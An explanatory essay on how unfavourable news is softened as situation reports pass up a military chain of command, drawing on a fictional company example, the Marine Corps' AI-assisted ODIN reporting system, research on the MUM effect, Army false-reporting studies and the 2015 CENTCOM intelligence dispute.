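# How bad news is softened on its way up a military chain of command, and what AI summaries do to it

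## How field reports reach a commander, and where AI now enters

An army passes information upward through a chain of command, in which each unit reports to the headquarters at the next level, or echelon. In most land forces a company of a hundred or more soldiers belongs to a battalion, the battalion to a brigade, the brigade to a division and the division to a corps. At regular intervals each unit sends the echelon above it a situation report, or sitrep, which gives its position, condition, activity and problems. The general at the top reads a summary of summaries rather than the companies' own sitreps, and unfavourable news often looks better by the time it arrives. The American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan are well-known examples.

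Armed forces have begun to give part of this summarizing to AI systems. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps moved its operational situation reports into an application that uses AI to combine them. How such a system affects bad news depends on where in the chain that news used to get lost, and a single report shows where that can happen.

### One report on its way up

Suppose that B Company, which should have 130 soldiers, holds Hill 214 above a road that its division needs. The company is fictional, and so are the unit sizes, report lengths and rating thresholds in this example. At 18:00 the company commander sends battalion a report of about 200 words, of which these lines matter most:

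> We are holding Hill 214. We have 78 of 130 fit for duty. Machine-gun ammunition is at 30 percent. Last night's resupply did not get through. If they attack tonight the way they did last night, I do not expect to keep the hill.

The battalion staff receives five such reports, totaling about 1,000 words, and has 200 words to summarize them for brigade, or about 40 per company. On B Company, the operations officer writes: "B Company holds Hill 214 with 78 of 130 fit and machine-gun ammunition at 30 percent. Resupply planned tonight. A further attack would put the position at risk." This summary keeps the figures but replaces the failed resupply run with a planned one and reduces the company commander's forecast of defeat to a risk.

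The brigade receives reports from four battalions and sends division 200 words and a chart. Each battalion has one row, coloured by its personnel strength. Green means at least 80 percent of full strength, amber means 65 percent up to 80, and red means anything lower. B Company is at 60 percent and would be red. But the other four companies in its battalion have 477 of their 520 soldiers, so the battalion has 555 of 650, or 85 percent, and its row is green. The brigade staff writes beside the chart, "2nd Battalion holding all positions. One company low on ammunition, resupply under way."

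The division staff combines the reports from three brigades, gives each brigade one row, and writes that 1st Brigade is holding and that resupply continues. The corps staff does the same with three divisions. If each staff needs two hours, the corps commander gets the briefing at 02:00, eight hours after the company commander wrote the original report. The corps commander sees a green row and a line about supply, although the company may have lost the hill by then.

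The staffs had to cut because the corps has 180 companies: three divisions of three brigades, each brigade with four battalions of five companies. The companies' reports total 36,000 words, and the corps commander receives 200, roughly one word per company. Commanders can also telephone or visit units, and their subordinates send urgent messages outside the routine cycle. A general who is worried about Hill 214 can call the battalion, but nothing in the 02:00 briefing gives the general a reason to call.

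Real reports also mix narrative, numbers and ratings. The US Army template in the Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report* is a form with numbered lines, starting with the date and time, the unit and its location. Marine Corps readiness reports, which tell headquarters how fit a unit is for its missions, combine ratings for resources and training with commanders' narratives and assessments, according to an outline of the governing order on the Semper Admin Portal, a reference site. Headquarters can use the ratings to compare a hundred units quickly. The narrative can include information that doesn't fit a number or a colour rating, such as the company commander's expectation of losing the hill.

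### Compression and softening

Compression means shortening a report so the next reader can use it. Softening is any change that makes bad news look better than it did in the original report. Staffs often do both in the same sentence, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards. But staffs seldom have to soften a report to shorten it. For example, "B Company may lose Hill 214 tonight" and the milder "B Company holds Hill 214, resupply coming" are both seven words long.

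Filtering is a broader term than softening. It covers any choice about what to pass on and what to leave out, whether or not it favours good news. A staff that dropped the same share of good and bad items would be filtering without softening.

Softening takes five main forms, and B Company's report offers an opening for each.

| Form | What the company reported | What the next echelon might read |
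|---|---|---|
| Omission | Last night's resupply did not get through | Nothing about last night |
| Delay | The commander's forecast, sent at 18:00 | The same forecast at 06:00, after the staff has waited to see whether tonight's resupply arrives |
| Milder wording | "I do not expect to keep the hill" | "A further attack would put the position at risk" |
| Better rating | 60 percent of full strength, which is red | Amber, because replacements are due this week |
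| Added good news | No successes to report | "Patrols took two prisoners and morale is high" |

The definition of softening does not depend on motive. The brigade officer who averaged five companies into one green row was following the chart's rules and may not have wanted to hide anything, but the row makes B Company's condition look better than the company's own report did. Reports can also make things look worse than they are, as when a commander understates the ammunition on hand to get more. A staff officer who has seen this happen may discount a true report of shortage, and so soften it in good faith.

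### What a language model does with a report

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. The user supplies a prompt, which usually consists of an instruction and the material to work on, such as "Summarize these company reports in 200 words for the brigade commander" followed by five reports. This instruction leaves the selection of what the commander most needs to know to the model. Adding "Begin with any position that a company expects to lose" would specify part of that selection.

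Software can write an extractive summary, which copies whole sentences from the source. For B Company it might be "Holding Hill 214. 78 of 130 fit for duty." That leaves out the worst of the news, but the sentences it includes keep the company commander's wording. Software can also write an abstractive summary, which rewrites the source in new sentences. It might read "B Company expects to lose Hill 214 if the enemy attacks again tonight", which is as blunt as the original and much shorter. It might also read "B Company retains Hill 214 despite personnel and supply challenges". Rewriting can soften the wording as well as leave things out, and it can add statements that are not in the source. Language models usually write abstractive summaries, though a user can tell them to quote.

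An AI summarization layer uses a language model to condense or merge one echelon's reports before the next echelon reads them. In the example, it could operate at battalion, at brigade, or at every headquarters up to corps. A staff officer might check its output against the original reports or forward it unchecked.

### ODIN, the Marine Corps' reporting system

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in putting AI into the reporting chain. Its Operational Data Integration Nexus, or ODIN, is an application inside the Maven Smart System, a software platform that gathers military data from many sources and displays it in one place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and names the data company Palantir as the main software integrator. The US Joint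 Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations around the world) and NATO allies use the Maven Smart System.

Maven is best known for targeting. According to CSIS, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Its scope has since widened. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September 2026 about work to add information on the readiness and disposition of forces, supply chains and budgets. Sitreps cover much of the same information.

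In June, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) made ODIN the official tool for operational sitreps from 7 July 2026. In this message to the whole service, Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, the deputy commandant for plans, policies and operations, also required commanders to activate their Maven licences and have key personnel do the same. A separate task order would give detailed instructions. The existing order on what a sitrep must contain stays in force until the Marine Corps issues its rewritten version. The message does not mention AI.

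A U.S. Marine Corps (2026) press release describes ODIN, a reporting system that uses AI. Before ODIN, units at each echelon wrote narrative situation reports and consolidated by hand the ones they received, a method that the service blamed for wasted time and "information silos". With ODIN, units enter structured data instead of prose. AI then combines data on personnel status, equipment readiness and logistics in a central dashboard that updates continuously for commanders. Some of the data comes automatically from existing databases, and neighbouring units can share theirs. The Marine Corps wants ODIN to become its "single source of truth" for operational data.

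Such a system could easily record B Company's 78 soldiers and its 30 percent of ammunition. The Marine Corps does not say in either document whether the system has a place for the commander's forecast, or whether battalion or brigade staff can change or withhold a company's entry before it reaches the dashboard. It also does not name the AI model, report any tests or give an error rate. It promises "vertical transparency" in the press release, which might mean that a general can open the company entry behind a battalion total, but gives no details.

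It is not clear whether ODIN uses a language model. Adding up soldiers and rounds takes only arithmetic, and a system that did only that would not strictly be an AI summarization layer. Maven does contain language models. CSIS lists Palantir tools within it that analyse uploaded documents, and others that let users build their own assistants. These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude model until 2026, when a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to require its vendors to remove Claude from their work for it. The replacement models had not been settled when CSIS wrote.

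Units still write some prose reports outside ODIN. The official message directs them to send after-action reports to the Marine Corps' training command, within 30 days for active units and 60 for reserves, although Military Times wrote that after-action reviews would move to ODIN along with sitreps. Units in combat must also send the service's History Division a chronology every month. These documents can give a full account of Hill 214, but they arrive several weeks too late for anyone to reinforce it.

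Coverage since the launch confirms the switch but adds little about how ODIN performs. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported in October that a Maven application had replaced the manual filing of sitreps, and that some 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before a training meeting in August. Until 1 October, the Marine Corps' licence covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret-level network. By Terrill's account, then, all units were ordered to report through ODIN almost three months before all commands had access to the platform. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), authorized personnel at every echelon can now have accounts. Each command must also appoint someone to lead the work and identify that person's counterparts at the echelons above and below. An updated implementation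 plan was still to come.

### GenAI.mil and other users

Staff officers can also put an AI summary between two echelons without ODIN, by using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Its users grew from 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026) to 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel in September. A senior official said that about half a million of them use generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher user count from another account of the same programme. That count conflicts with the 1.7 million total, though the officials may have been counting different things.

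On either figure, the portal gives most people who write or read military reports access to a summarizing tool. How often they use it for sitreps is unknown. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, counted tens of millions of prompts in the first six months but did not break them down by purpose. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force already streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the headquarters above it, the XVIII Airborne Corps, which is a sign that the tool is in use at the echelons discussed here.

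*'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said in June 2026 they were also using AI to generate reports to Congress. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US military, announced that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence products by June 2026, with "no human hands" involved in that template or its dissemination. His words come second-hand from the website 3DTested and describe a plan, so they are weak evidence of what commanders now receive.

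In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen, two researchers at Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well, and that it kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. But when they repeated, on another day, a conversation about which military documents would benefit from summaries, Copilot gave a different list for no apparent reason. They considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military use. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models summarize. Inconsistency would still matter in a chain of command, because two battalions with identical troubles ought to be described the same way in the brigade's report.

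An AI summarization layer could amplify the softening, remove it or relocate it. It would amplify the softening if the model made B Company's forecast a little milder and the staffs kept making it milder too. It could remove the softening if it carried the company's own words and figures directly to corps, because battalion and brigade would have no chance to soften them. It would relocate the softening if the filtering stopped at one point in the chain and reappeared at another. For example, the company commander might enter a more hopeful figure in the first place, knowing that the corps commander will see every entry within minutes. Whether people would do that depends on why they hold back bad news.

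## Why people hold back bad news from their superiors

People tend to withhold or delay bad news more than good news, even when the recipient has no power over them. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, from the phrase "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Their first experiment on it, in 1970, involved no bosses or employees. Later researchers studied people giving news to someone who controls their career, which is closer to the position of a company commander writing to battalion.

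### The 1970 experiment

Rosen and Tesser wanted to find out whether people withhold news simply because it is bad, so they needed messengers who had not caused the news, did not know the recipient and had nothing obvious to gain or lose by passing it on. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they told participants that they would be comparing deodorants. While each participant worked, an experimenter came in with a message for Glenn Lester, who had not yet arrived. The message said that Lester should call home immediately because there was very good news for him or, in the other version of the experiment, very bad news. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester, and soon afterwards an actor playing him walked in.

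*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester he had a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also told him that it was good. When it was bad, only 26 percent told him that it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. In a sample of 36, these percentages work out at 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19. According to The Decision Lab, only nine people told him everything as soon as he came in when the news was good, and only two when it was bad. Participants in both versions felt equally responsible for passing on the message.

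Almost everyone mentioned the message, but most of those with bad news didn't say it was bad. The battalion officer did something similar by reporting B Company's expected loss of Hill 214 as only a risk.

Later experiments found this reluctance to share bad news among friends as well as strangers. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, put the usual size of the effect at a correlation of about 0.30 to 0.40. Squaring the correlation shows that whether news is good or bad accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in how readily people pass it on. Psychologists consider this a medium-sized effect, so many people may still deliver bad news promptly.

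Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Dibble cites a study of an agency for disabled people, whose staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

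If people are slower to give bad news than good news, they may dislike giving bad news or enjoy giving good news. Dibble tested this in an experiment with 114 participants, in which senders gave a stranger a high, medium or low test score. Senders' delay and reluctance both increased steadily as the score fell, so they gave good news faster than average news, and bad news more slowly. Eagerness to report successes can also keep problems out of a 200-word summary, because each success takes up space that a problem could have had.

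### Rival explanations

Head and colleagues list six reasons for holding back bad news that Tesser and Rosen proposed in 1975. Messengers may feel guilty, fear that the recipient will think badly of them, or want to avoid upsetting the recipient. They may also dislike having to put on a sombre mood, prefer to tell people what they want to hear, or be unsure whether it is their place to speak. Later debate has mostly been about fear of being judged, private discomfort and concern for the recipient.

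In 1987 Charles Bond and Evan Anderson designed an experiment to separate public motives for hesitating from private ones. Someone who fears being judged should hesitate mainly when the recipient is watching, while someone who feels discomfort or sympathy should hesitate either way. Participants had to report a pass or a fail on a supposed intelligence test to the test-taker, who was secretly working for the experimenters. Some believed the test-taker could see them, and others believed they were invisible. As Dibble reports, participants who announced a failure while visible took the longest, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Bond and Anderson concluded that people display reluctance to avoid seeming callous.

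Bond and Anderson's evidence is strong because they timed what people did. But the test-taker was a stranger, and people may worry less about their image with someone who knows them well. Dibble therefore compared friends with strangers, using 165 pairs of women and a fake test score of either 30 or 85 percent. People again took longer to deliver the low score, but friendship made no significant difference.

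*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) makes the best case that people hold back bad news out of concern for the recipient. In this experiment, 360 students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. In the scenario, the friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by email. Dibble excluded 51 students who misremembered how the friend had made contact, which left 309. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average reluctance to share the result was 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. The type of news accounted for 53 percent of the variation in reluctance. The means of contact made no significant difference, with averages of 3.87 in person, 3.96 by text and 3.55 by email.

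Dibble then used regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with reluctance when the others were held constant. Fear of distressing the friend had a standardized coefficient of 0.79, meaning that reluctance rose by 0.79 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fear. The coefficient for fear of being blamed was 0.12, and fear of being judged was not a statistically significant predictor.

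These results conflict less with Bond and Anderson's than they seem to. Dibble's students described their feelings about an imagined friend, and they may have made themselves sound more considerate than they are. According to The Decision Lab, Bond and Anderson had raised this objection to self-reports. Students who felt reluctant also did not always intend to withhold the news. The type of news accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in how likely they were to tell the friend. A company commander may also dread sending a report and still send it.

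The finding about channels is also narrow, because Dibble varied how the friend asked but not how the student answered. Dibble cites a 1999 experiment by Sussman and Sproull in which people delivered bad news more thoroughly and with less distortion by email. An officer who types figures into ODIN is in a similar position, which is some reason to expect franker reports there than in a face-to-face briefing.

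People are much less reluctant to pass on bad news when it concerns someone other than the listener. In a 1972 experiment that Head and colleagues describe, participants learned of good or bad news for one of two people who had just left a waiting room. When the person concerned came back, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person came back, 85 percent told the whole story. Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke (2001), in *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences*, note that research on rumours also suggests people are sometimes less reluctant to pass on bad news. A neighbouring company may therefore hear about the failed resupply run before the commander responsible for it.

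### What rank adds

A superior can affect a subordinate's pay, duties and promotion, so giving bad news to a superior is riskier than giving it to a stranger. Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, argue that subordinates who disagree with a superior tend to stay silent or make the point vaguely or indirectly. They call this the "hierarchical mum effect" and expect it to happen more as the difference in rank grows.

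Bisel and colleagues offer these as propositions for others to test. In support, they cite interviews by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in which 34 of 40 employees said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reasons were fear of being seen negatively and of damaging the relationship. Such fears have some basis. Warren (2019) reports in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* that people like the bearers of bad news less. The interviews are weaker evidence of how often employees stay silent, because someone who kept quiet once in ten years counts the same as someone who does so every week.

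Athanassiades, who studied upward distortion in the 1970s, saw it as a way for subordinates to pursue their own goals. If subordinates keep quiet to protect their careers, the most ambitious should distort the most. In the classic 1962 study, William Read asked industrial managers and their superiors to rank the problems in the managers' jobs by difficulty, and measured how accurately they communicated by how closely their rankings agreed. Agreement was lower for managers who were keener on promotion. This evidence is indirect, because the rankings could also differ if a superior had not listened.

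Later results on ambition were mixed, so it is a poor guide to who is softening reports. *Why Do Subordinates Lie to Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000) notes that Athanassiades also linked ambition to distortion, but that Gaines found the opposite in 1980. Hubbell attributes the conflict to measurement, since Gaines distinguished several types of message with different amounts of distortion. In Hubbell's own earlier test, highly ambitious people tended to choose more truthful messages than less ambitious people. They may have reasoned that a boss who discovers a distortion will be angrier than one who hears bad news.

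The evidence on trust is more consistent. In three laboratory experiments in 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts varied whether people sent information up, down or sideways in an organization, and how far they trusted the recipient. Participants sent superiors a more favourable selection of the information and withheld more from recipients they distrusted. In 1986, Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 employees across eight ranks of a public utility. The Decision Lab reports that employees who trusted their supervisor reported distorting information less, while those who were unsure what their role required reported distorting it more. Fulk and Mani counted summarization, in which the sender emphasizes some parts of a message and keeps others brief, as one of four types of distortion. In *Can we talk?* (2021), Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues surveyed staff at a large healthcare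 organization and found that those who felt empowered withheld less bad news from their managers.

Subordinates who do report bad news often soften it. The psychologist Fiona Lee found that they use politeness to do this, according to The Decision Lab. They may also put the good news first. Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny found that people giving mixed news prefer this order, while recipients overwhelmingly want the bad news first. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* warns that starting with the good news can lead people to play down or ignore the most important information. Even B Company's frank report opened with "We are holding Hill 214" and left the expected loss to the last line, where a hurried reader is most likely to miss it.

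### How far the findings apply to soldiers

Nobody had asked Rosen and Tesser's participants to tell Lester anything, and some may have thought it was not their place. A company commander filing a routine sitrep does not have that excuse, because commanders have a duty to report.

Experiments with assigned messengers suggest that a duty to report bad news reduces delay more than it reduces softening. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell their subordinates about budget decisions. The students most often chose to deliver refusals face to face, although the researchers had expected them to use a memo or the telephone. The same paper describes a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher in which superiors gave feedback sooner when a subordinate had performed poorly. Yet Dibble cites Fisher's experiment as evidence that people make negative information sound more positive.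 In both experiments, the messengers were giving news to subordinates, who could not punish them, so the results may not hold for reports to a superior officer.

A duty to report does not guarantee that the information arrives. *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups*, a US Army research report, found that people passed on 17 to 80 percent of the required information, depending on the channel. These figures include losses of every kind, so they are evidence of filtering but not necessarily of softening.

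US soldiers can also be punished under Article 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice for making an official statement they know to be false, with intent to deceive. This gives B Company's commander a strong reason not to report 100 fit soldiers when the company has 78. It deters milder wording or a hopeful forecast much less, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the statement was false. The threat of punishment may therefore lead commanders to soften the narrative instead of the figures.

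Silence could also be more common in the military because officers depend on their superiors' evaluations for promotion and cannot move to another employer at the same rank. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes a "rally around the chief" effect in the Pentagon, where nearly all generals and admirals want higher rank and can easily shut out views that challenge their service chief. The commentary is informed opinion, and its writers did not measure the effect.

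Combat can also make people more candid. A commander who needs ammunition tonight has good reason to be blunt, because soldiers may die if battalion misunderstands, but one whose attack has just failed has less to gain from a full account. None of the experiments put lives at risk, so they cannot show whether the pressure to be candid or the pressure to hold back is stronger in combat.

The closest direct test is *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* (Strauss, 2011), which surveyed senior civilian employees of the US Army. It tested whether their inclination to distort bad news for superiors was correlated with their relationship with their superior or with three personality traits, such as tolerance of ambiguity. It found only a few weak correlations and no conclusive evidence for any of the four factors. It is reasonable to expect some MUM effect in a battalion,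 since the effect appears in so many other settings. But the usual correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 comes mostly from students with no duty to report and no career at stake, so the figure for soldiers could be higher or lower.

### Lying and sincere optimism

Most of these experiments involve people who know the bad news and hold it back. A report can also be too hopeful because its writer is. Suppose a battalion officer writes "Resupply planned tonight" about B Company. Brigade would read the same words in each of three cases. If the officer knows that no trucks are available, the sentence is a lie. If the plan is real but the officer omits that last night's resupply failed, in order to avoid an awkward call from brigade, the sentence is true but deceptive. If the officer has heard that the road is clear and sincerely expects the trucks to get through, the sentence is optimistic.

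Hubbell defines deception as the intentional manipulation of relevant information, which covers much more than false statements. The definition draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which require speakers to say enough, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. A sender can deceive by deliberately breaking any of them. The battalion officer could leave out the failed resupply run, invent a successful one, praise the drivers instead, or write that supply "is progressing". The definition excludes optimists because they do not intend to mislead anyone.

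Optimism can still bias reports towards good news. Dibble also analysed video recordings of the friends and strangers who gave each other test scores. Senders questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. They may have been comforting the recipient, or they may have believed what they said, because people easily find fault with unwelcome evidence. A headquarters that demands confirmation of every reported shortage but accepts every reported success at once will delay bad news even if nobody lies.

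Independent checks can deter lies, because a liar knows the truth and has reason to fear being caught. For example, brigade could compare the battalion's report with the supply depot's records. People who keep quiet out of fear need protection from blame. Bisel and colleagues propose anonymous channels for these people, but warn that superiors may disregard anonymous criticism. Anonymity is also hard to arrange for a sitrep, since B Company has only one commander and readers would know who the report came from.

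An optimist would write the same report anonymously or under oath. It helps more to ask for forecasts that brigade can check against events, such as an 80 percent chance that the trucks arrive by midnight, and to record how often they come true. If only half of the runs that a battalion rates at 80 percent succeed, brigade can adjust for the difference. This record does not show whether the officer was lying, because a liar's forecasts would fail too. The officer's actions can be a better clue. A commander who reports that a hill is safe while moving the command post off it probably does not believe the report. Without such a sign, punishment is risky, because an officer reprimanded for an honest forecast that turned out wrong may stop making forecasts.

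## How superiors' reactions shape what they are told

People tend to dislike whoever brings them bad news, even when that person did nothing to cause it, which gives subordinates a reason to hold bad news back. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) showed this dislike in eleven experiments. In the first, a random drawing decided whether the news was good or bad. Participants rated messengers who brought bad news as less likeable, although the messengers had no control over the draw.

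John and colleagues think people dislike the messenger partly because they want to make sense of chance events. Bad news made participants want an explanation, and when the experimenters strengthened that wish, participants disliked the messenger more. Participants who disliked the messenger also tended to believe that the messenger had wished them ill. A bad mood does not explain the dislike, because participants did not dislike bystanders in the same way. The dislike also differed from people's reaction to information they disagree with.

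Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. If this holds in a headquarters, softening makes the eventual reaction worse. A brigade that has read for a week that supply is on track would be more surprised to hear that B Company has lost Hill 214, and harder on the officer who reports it. Learning that the messenger meant well reduced the dislike, but an apology or a show of sympathy was not enough, according to Everyday Psych's blog summary, *The Bearer of Bad News*.

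These experiments isolate the unfair part of the reaction, since the messengers were blameless. A company commander who reports a lost hill may have made mistakes that helped lose it, and a superior may be right to be angry. The experiments also measured liking, and a superior who dislikes a subordinate may not give him a poor evaluation or remove him from command. Superiors can get softened reports without disliking anyone if they demand more than their subordinates can do or ask for more proof when the news is bad.

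### Demands that nobody can meet

A 2002 US Army War College study found that higher headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in the 256 days they had available. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general checked 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks in the cycle that prepared them for deployment. A commander in this position can admit to falling short or report training that did not take place.

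For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two retired Army officers who work at the War College, asked officers whether they submitted false reports. They spoke with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two training bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff officers, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most conversations began with firm denials. After about 20 minutes, officers started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples. In one squad of nine, the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. A captain had reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if they had to move.

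Officers could seldom realistically admit the shortfall. One officer said that a company commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would look like a failure because every other commander had reported 100. The false reports raised the standard for everyone else. The Army was also shrinking, which made officers more anxious about standing out.

The people who received these reports often knew the reports were wrong. Staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and one had sent in inaccurate data himself in an earlier post. A colonel described a brigade commander whose situation report was due on Friday. The battalions had to report on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, so the companies described events that had not happened yet. Everyone involved, including the battalion commander, knew the company reports were inaccurate. Wong and Gerras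 call this "mutually agreed deception". A superior who discounts all reports for this reason also discounts the honest ones, and cannot tell which units are in trouble.

Officers described similar habits in war zones. Ratings of allied forces dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose to green by the time it was ready to leave, which made each American unit look successful. Some officers did not report contact with the enemy because every contact required a PowerPoint account called a storyboard. A captain who did file storyboards began copying them from earlier incidents.

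But the same group of officers said they took great care over some reports. One said people sent prompt and accurate messages when troops were in a fight or casualties needed evacuation, because they knew what the messages were for. Another was careful with anything a commander would use to make a decision, and less careful with figures that went to a staff. On this evidence, B Company's report of low ammunition is more trustworthy than its training statistics.

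*Lying to Ourselves* is good evidence that false compliance reports were common and that officers of many ranks regarded them as normal. People rarely invent admissions that make them look dishonest, and the Army required more training than units had time to complete, which made some false reporting almost inevitable. The paper is poor evidence of how common false reports were, because Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, count how many officers admitted to what, or check any report against records. Their claim that most Army officers routinely lie goes further than their method can support. Most of their examples also concern paperwork, and officers who falsify a training certificate may still report a battle honestly. Wong and Gerras doubt that false reporting stays confined to paperwork, because each officer decides alone which requirements are trivial. For example, some of the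 officers they met thought it acceptable to hide an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered that a serious breach of duty.

### How an unequal standard of proof biases a report

A headquarters can also mislead the one above it with a report in which every sentence is true. Suppose a brigade receives ten favourable and ten unfavourable reports in a day, all correct and each from a single source. Before its deadline, the staff can find a second source for only three of the favourable reports and three of the unfavourable ones. What division reads then depends on the rule the brigade applies.

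| Brigade's rule | Good reports sent on | Bad reports sent on | Share of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source is enough for any report | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Every report needs two sources | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Good news needs one source, bad news two | 10 | 3 | 23% |

The unequal rule lets through more information than the strict one, but it makes a mixed day look like a good one. Division could correct for the bias if it knew the rule and knew that three in ten bad reports get through, since three bad reports would then imply about ten. It cannot if the rule is unwritten, or if the staff does not realize it is applying one.

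### The dispute at US Central Command

In 2015, intelligence analysts at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, accused their superiors of applying such a rule. After Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, the command's intelligence directorate wrote daily reports on the war for its commander, General Lloyd Austin.

Intelligence staffs usually assess the enemy and leave friendly forces to the operations staff. Here the analysts also had to assess the Iraqi army, which American officers in Iraq were training. A report that an Iraqi unit had run away therefore reflected badly on American generals. One of the directorate's leaders said that analysts who made such assessments "would almost always get beat up".

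The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) is the fullest public account of the dispute. In May 2015, two analysts alleged that the senior intelligence leaders, chiefly the director, Major General Steven Grove, and the deputy director, Gregory Ryckman, had imposed a false story in which Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. Other analysts said that good news passed quickly through editing, while bad news was questioned closely and met with demands for more sources. They also said that editors softened the wording about Iraqi troops, changing "retreated" to "relocated" and describing slow troops as "deliberate".

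Investigators interviewed 82 of the command's analysts about these claims. Forty believed at least one of them. Thirty-three believed that leaders imposed a story, 21 that bad news needed more proof, and 22 that it needed more sources. The figures on proof and sources are probably too low, because the investigators did not ask 34 of the analysts those questions. If all 21 who believed that bad news needed more proof were among the 48 who were asked, they made up 44 percent of that group.

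Grove, Ryckman and Austin denied the allegations. Austin said he got bad news at all hours and could not win a war with false information. The intelligence leaders said they wanted standard military terms in place of emotional language, and that many drafts were badly written or unsupported by their sources. Several analysts agreed with them. One defended Grove's habit of letting new information "bake" (waiting to see whether other reports confirmed it), saying that first reports are often wrong.

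#### What the Inspector General rejected

After 152 interviews and a search of more than 17 million files, the Department of Defense Inspector General found no falsified intelligence, no intentional or systematic distortion, and no misconduct. Some of the analysts' examples were weaker than they had seemed. One was a daily summary that called an Islamic State attack on the Al Asad air base "unsuccessful" and left out that the attackers had broken through the perimeter before they died. But a detailed account had reached more than 150 addresses within hours, so the summary did not hide the breach from commanders.

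The investigators also compared first drafts with final versions in a random sample of 140 intelligence products. The overall tone towards Islamic State changed in 14 of them, becoming more favourable to the group in nine and less favourable in five, which is the opposite of what the complainants alleged. But 30 individual edits made Islamic State look weaker, while 15 made it look stronger. Seven edits made the Iraqi forces look stronger and eight made them look weaker.

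The Inspector General judged that the 30 to 15 split was not statistically significant at the 90 percent level. If each edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time. But the edits were not independent, because they came from at most 32 documents and a small group of editors, so the 4 percent figure makes the evidence of bias look stronger than it is. The sample does not establish whether the edits were biased.

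It also provides little evidence about standards of proof. A comparison of drafts can show what editors changed or deleted, but not what analysts never wrote down. The Inspector General concluded that some analysts censored themselves because they thought their leaders would reject certain assessments. The sample would also omit any report that Grove left to develop before anyone drafted a page about it.

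#### What the Inspector General confirmed

The strongest evidence of an unequal standard comes from the leaders' own instructions. On a draft about Iraqi troop movements, Ryckman wrote that analysts should "NEVER" comment on this kind of action without confirmation from the American headquarters in Iraq, though he later changed this to "VERY SELDOM". The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the leaders relied too heavily on reports from commanders in the field. They sometimes left out intelligence that those commanders had not confirmed, instead of including it with a caveat. With few American troops in Iraq, analysts often had no second source. By the time they found one, the original report was sometimes too old to publish.

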